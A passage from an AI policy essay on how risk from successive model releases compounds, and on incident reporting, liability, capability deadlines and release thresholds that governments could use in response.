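$$R_{10} = R_0 \times 1.05^{10} \approx 1.63 \times R_0$$

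If each developer's release adds 5% to the existing risk, the total rises by about 63% after ten releases and more than doubles after 15. Wallace and colleagues warned about this accumulation when they tested OpenAI's gpt-oss.

The problem arises because each developer compares its model with a world that already includes the previous releases. If a regulator instead compared every release with the risk before the first one and allowed a total increase of 20%, the fourth release would exceed the limit, at 21.6%. This would be a better test of the total danger, but it would be awkward to apply because the fourth developer could fairly complain that its model was no worse than the other three.

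The sum can also overstate the increase in risk. If five of the ten models only duplicate abilities the others already provide, they add almost nothing, and the total increase is about 28%. Defences can also improve between releases. To cancel out a 5% increase, defenders have to remove about 4.8% of the risk that exists after it. If they do that after every release, the total risk does not grow.

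The clauses about rivals have the same weakness as the marginal comparison. A developer that relaxes its safeguards after a rival's release may find that it has added little to the overall risk, because the baseline now includes the rival's model. The next developer can then include both models in its baseline and make the same argument. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective slows this process, but would stop it only if someone were tracking the total risk.

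### What gradual risk asks of governments

Governments need better records of how people misuse AI. An OECD monitor that collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards recorded about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. These counts don't show how fast harm is growing, because software sorts the reports and journalists may be paying more attention to AI. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also found that fewer than 30% of the countries they assessed had relatively stable systems for reporting incidents and near misses.

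The reporting duties in the California and New York laws won't fill this gap. They focus on serious failures at large developers, whereas much gradual harm consists of thousands of small crimes that may not involve those developers. Banks, hospitals, schools and police forces see more of these crimes. A bank could record whether a fraud involved a cloned voice, how much money the customer lost and which check failed. It should also report its total number of frauds, because a rise in AI-assisted fraud means something different if other fraud is falling. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that regulators could often act on such reports with the powers they already have.

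Rules can also name a fixed capability and the date by which attackers will probably have it. When a frontier model first completes a certain type of attack, a regulator could estimate from recent experience that open models will do the same in four to seven months. Until then, the few developers whose models have the ability would have the strictest duties, and would have to vet customers and monitor accounts. Hosting companies and utilities would have to meet a stated standard of defence by the end of the fourth month. The early date is safer because being ready three months too soon does much less harm than being three months late. Some utilities couldn't meet such a deadline, so the regulator would have to start from forecasts, before any model had the ability, and help the poorest utilities pay for the work.

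Liability works well for harms that have an identifiable victim and a company that could have prevented them. The operators of a website that sells fake nudes know what it is for, and a court can make them pay. Claims against model developers are harder when many models have made a crime slightly easier and the victim can't tell which one the criminal used. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980, when it allowed women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken, to seek damages from several manufacturers according to their market share. The women couldn't identify which company had made the pills.

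A court could try to divide the cost of AI-assisted fraud in the same way, but AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, whereas DES pills were essentially alike. Nobody knows an open-weight model's market share among criminals. I think liability will work better against companies that sell harmful services or ignore repeated warnings than as a general charge on developers.

Defensive spending has to be steady as well. In the example of ten releases, defenders keep up if they remove 4.8% of the risk each time, but the increases compound if they wait for a disaster. A government that pays for one large security programme after each scandal will often be behind. A smaller annual budget for installing patches, replacing old equipment and training staff would work better, partly because new flaws keep appearing.

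### Where a threshold works better

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, propose different triggers for different policies. They recommend that security policy respond to abilities demonstrated in tests, before a model is widely available. Economic policy can respond to observed effects, such as job losses and falling wages. They think support for research and technical expertise should continue regardless of forecasts. Language models wrote most of this RAND report under the direction of researchers, who checked and revised the text.

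Governments can correct some harms after they appear, but may not be able to correct others. A government that waits for evidence that a new model increases fraud can still tighten the rules, although people lose money in the meantime. But if it waits for evidence that a model helps people start epidemics, it may not get that evidence until an epidemic has started. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly recommend long-term monitoring where effects accumulate slowly, and capability thresholds set in advance where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

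An open-weight release strengthens the case for a threshold because nobody can undo it. The threshold should be based on what the model can do with its safeguards removed, as in OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. Officials can still use a computation threshold to decide which models to test first, but they should also test any model below it that performs about as well as one above it. Otherwise they will miss developers that catch up using less computation.

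Sarma and colleagues warn against treating thresholds as trip wires that automatically set off a particular response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. The researchers would rather use milestones to prompt a reassessment. For example, a system that could complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself should make planners reconsider any assumption that advanced AI is far away.

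That is good advice for broad measures of progress. It is less convincing for an ability that could cause irreversible harm, because a company under commercial pressure can keep reassessing until it finds a reason to release. A reasonable compromise is to pause the release automatically when a system crosses the threshold, until an independent body has reviewed the evidence. That body could then choose restrictions to suit the circumstances.

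Shared rules would also reduce the pressure from rivals. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. The proposal mainly concerns how far future systems may exceed human abilities, and it leaves open exactly where the first threshold lies and how a developer would pass the check. It would do little to restrain developers that refuse to join.

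Governments can wait for evidence of harm more safely in economic policy, but they can't leave all the preparation until then. Sarma and colleagues point out that improving unemployment insurance and retraining programmes takes years of legislative and administrative work. A government can reasonably wait to see which workers lose their jobs before deciding whom to pay, if it has already built a system to pay them.
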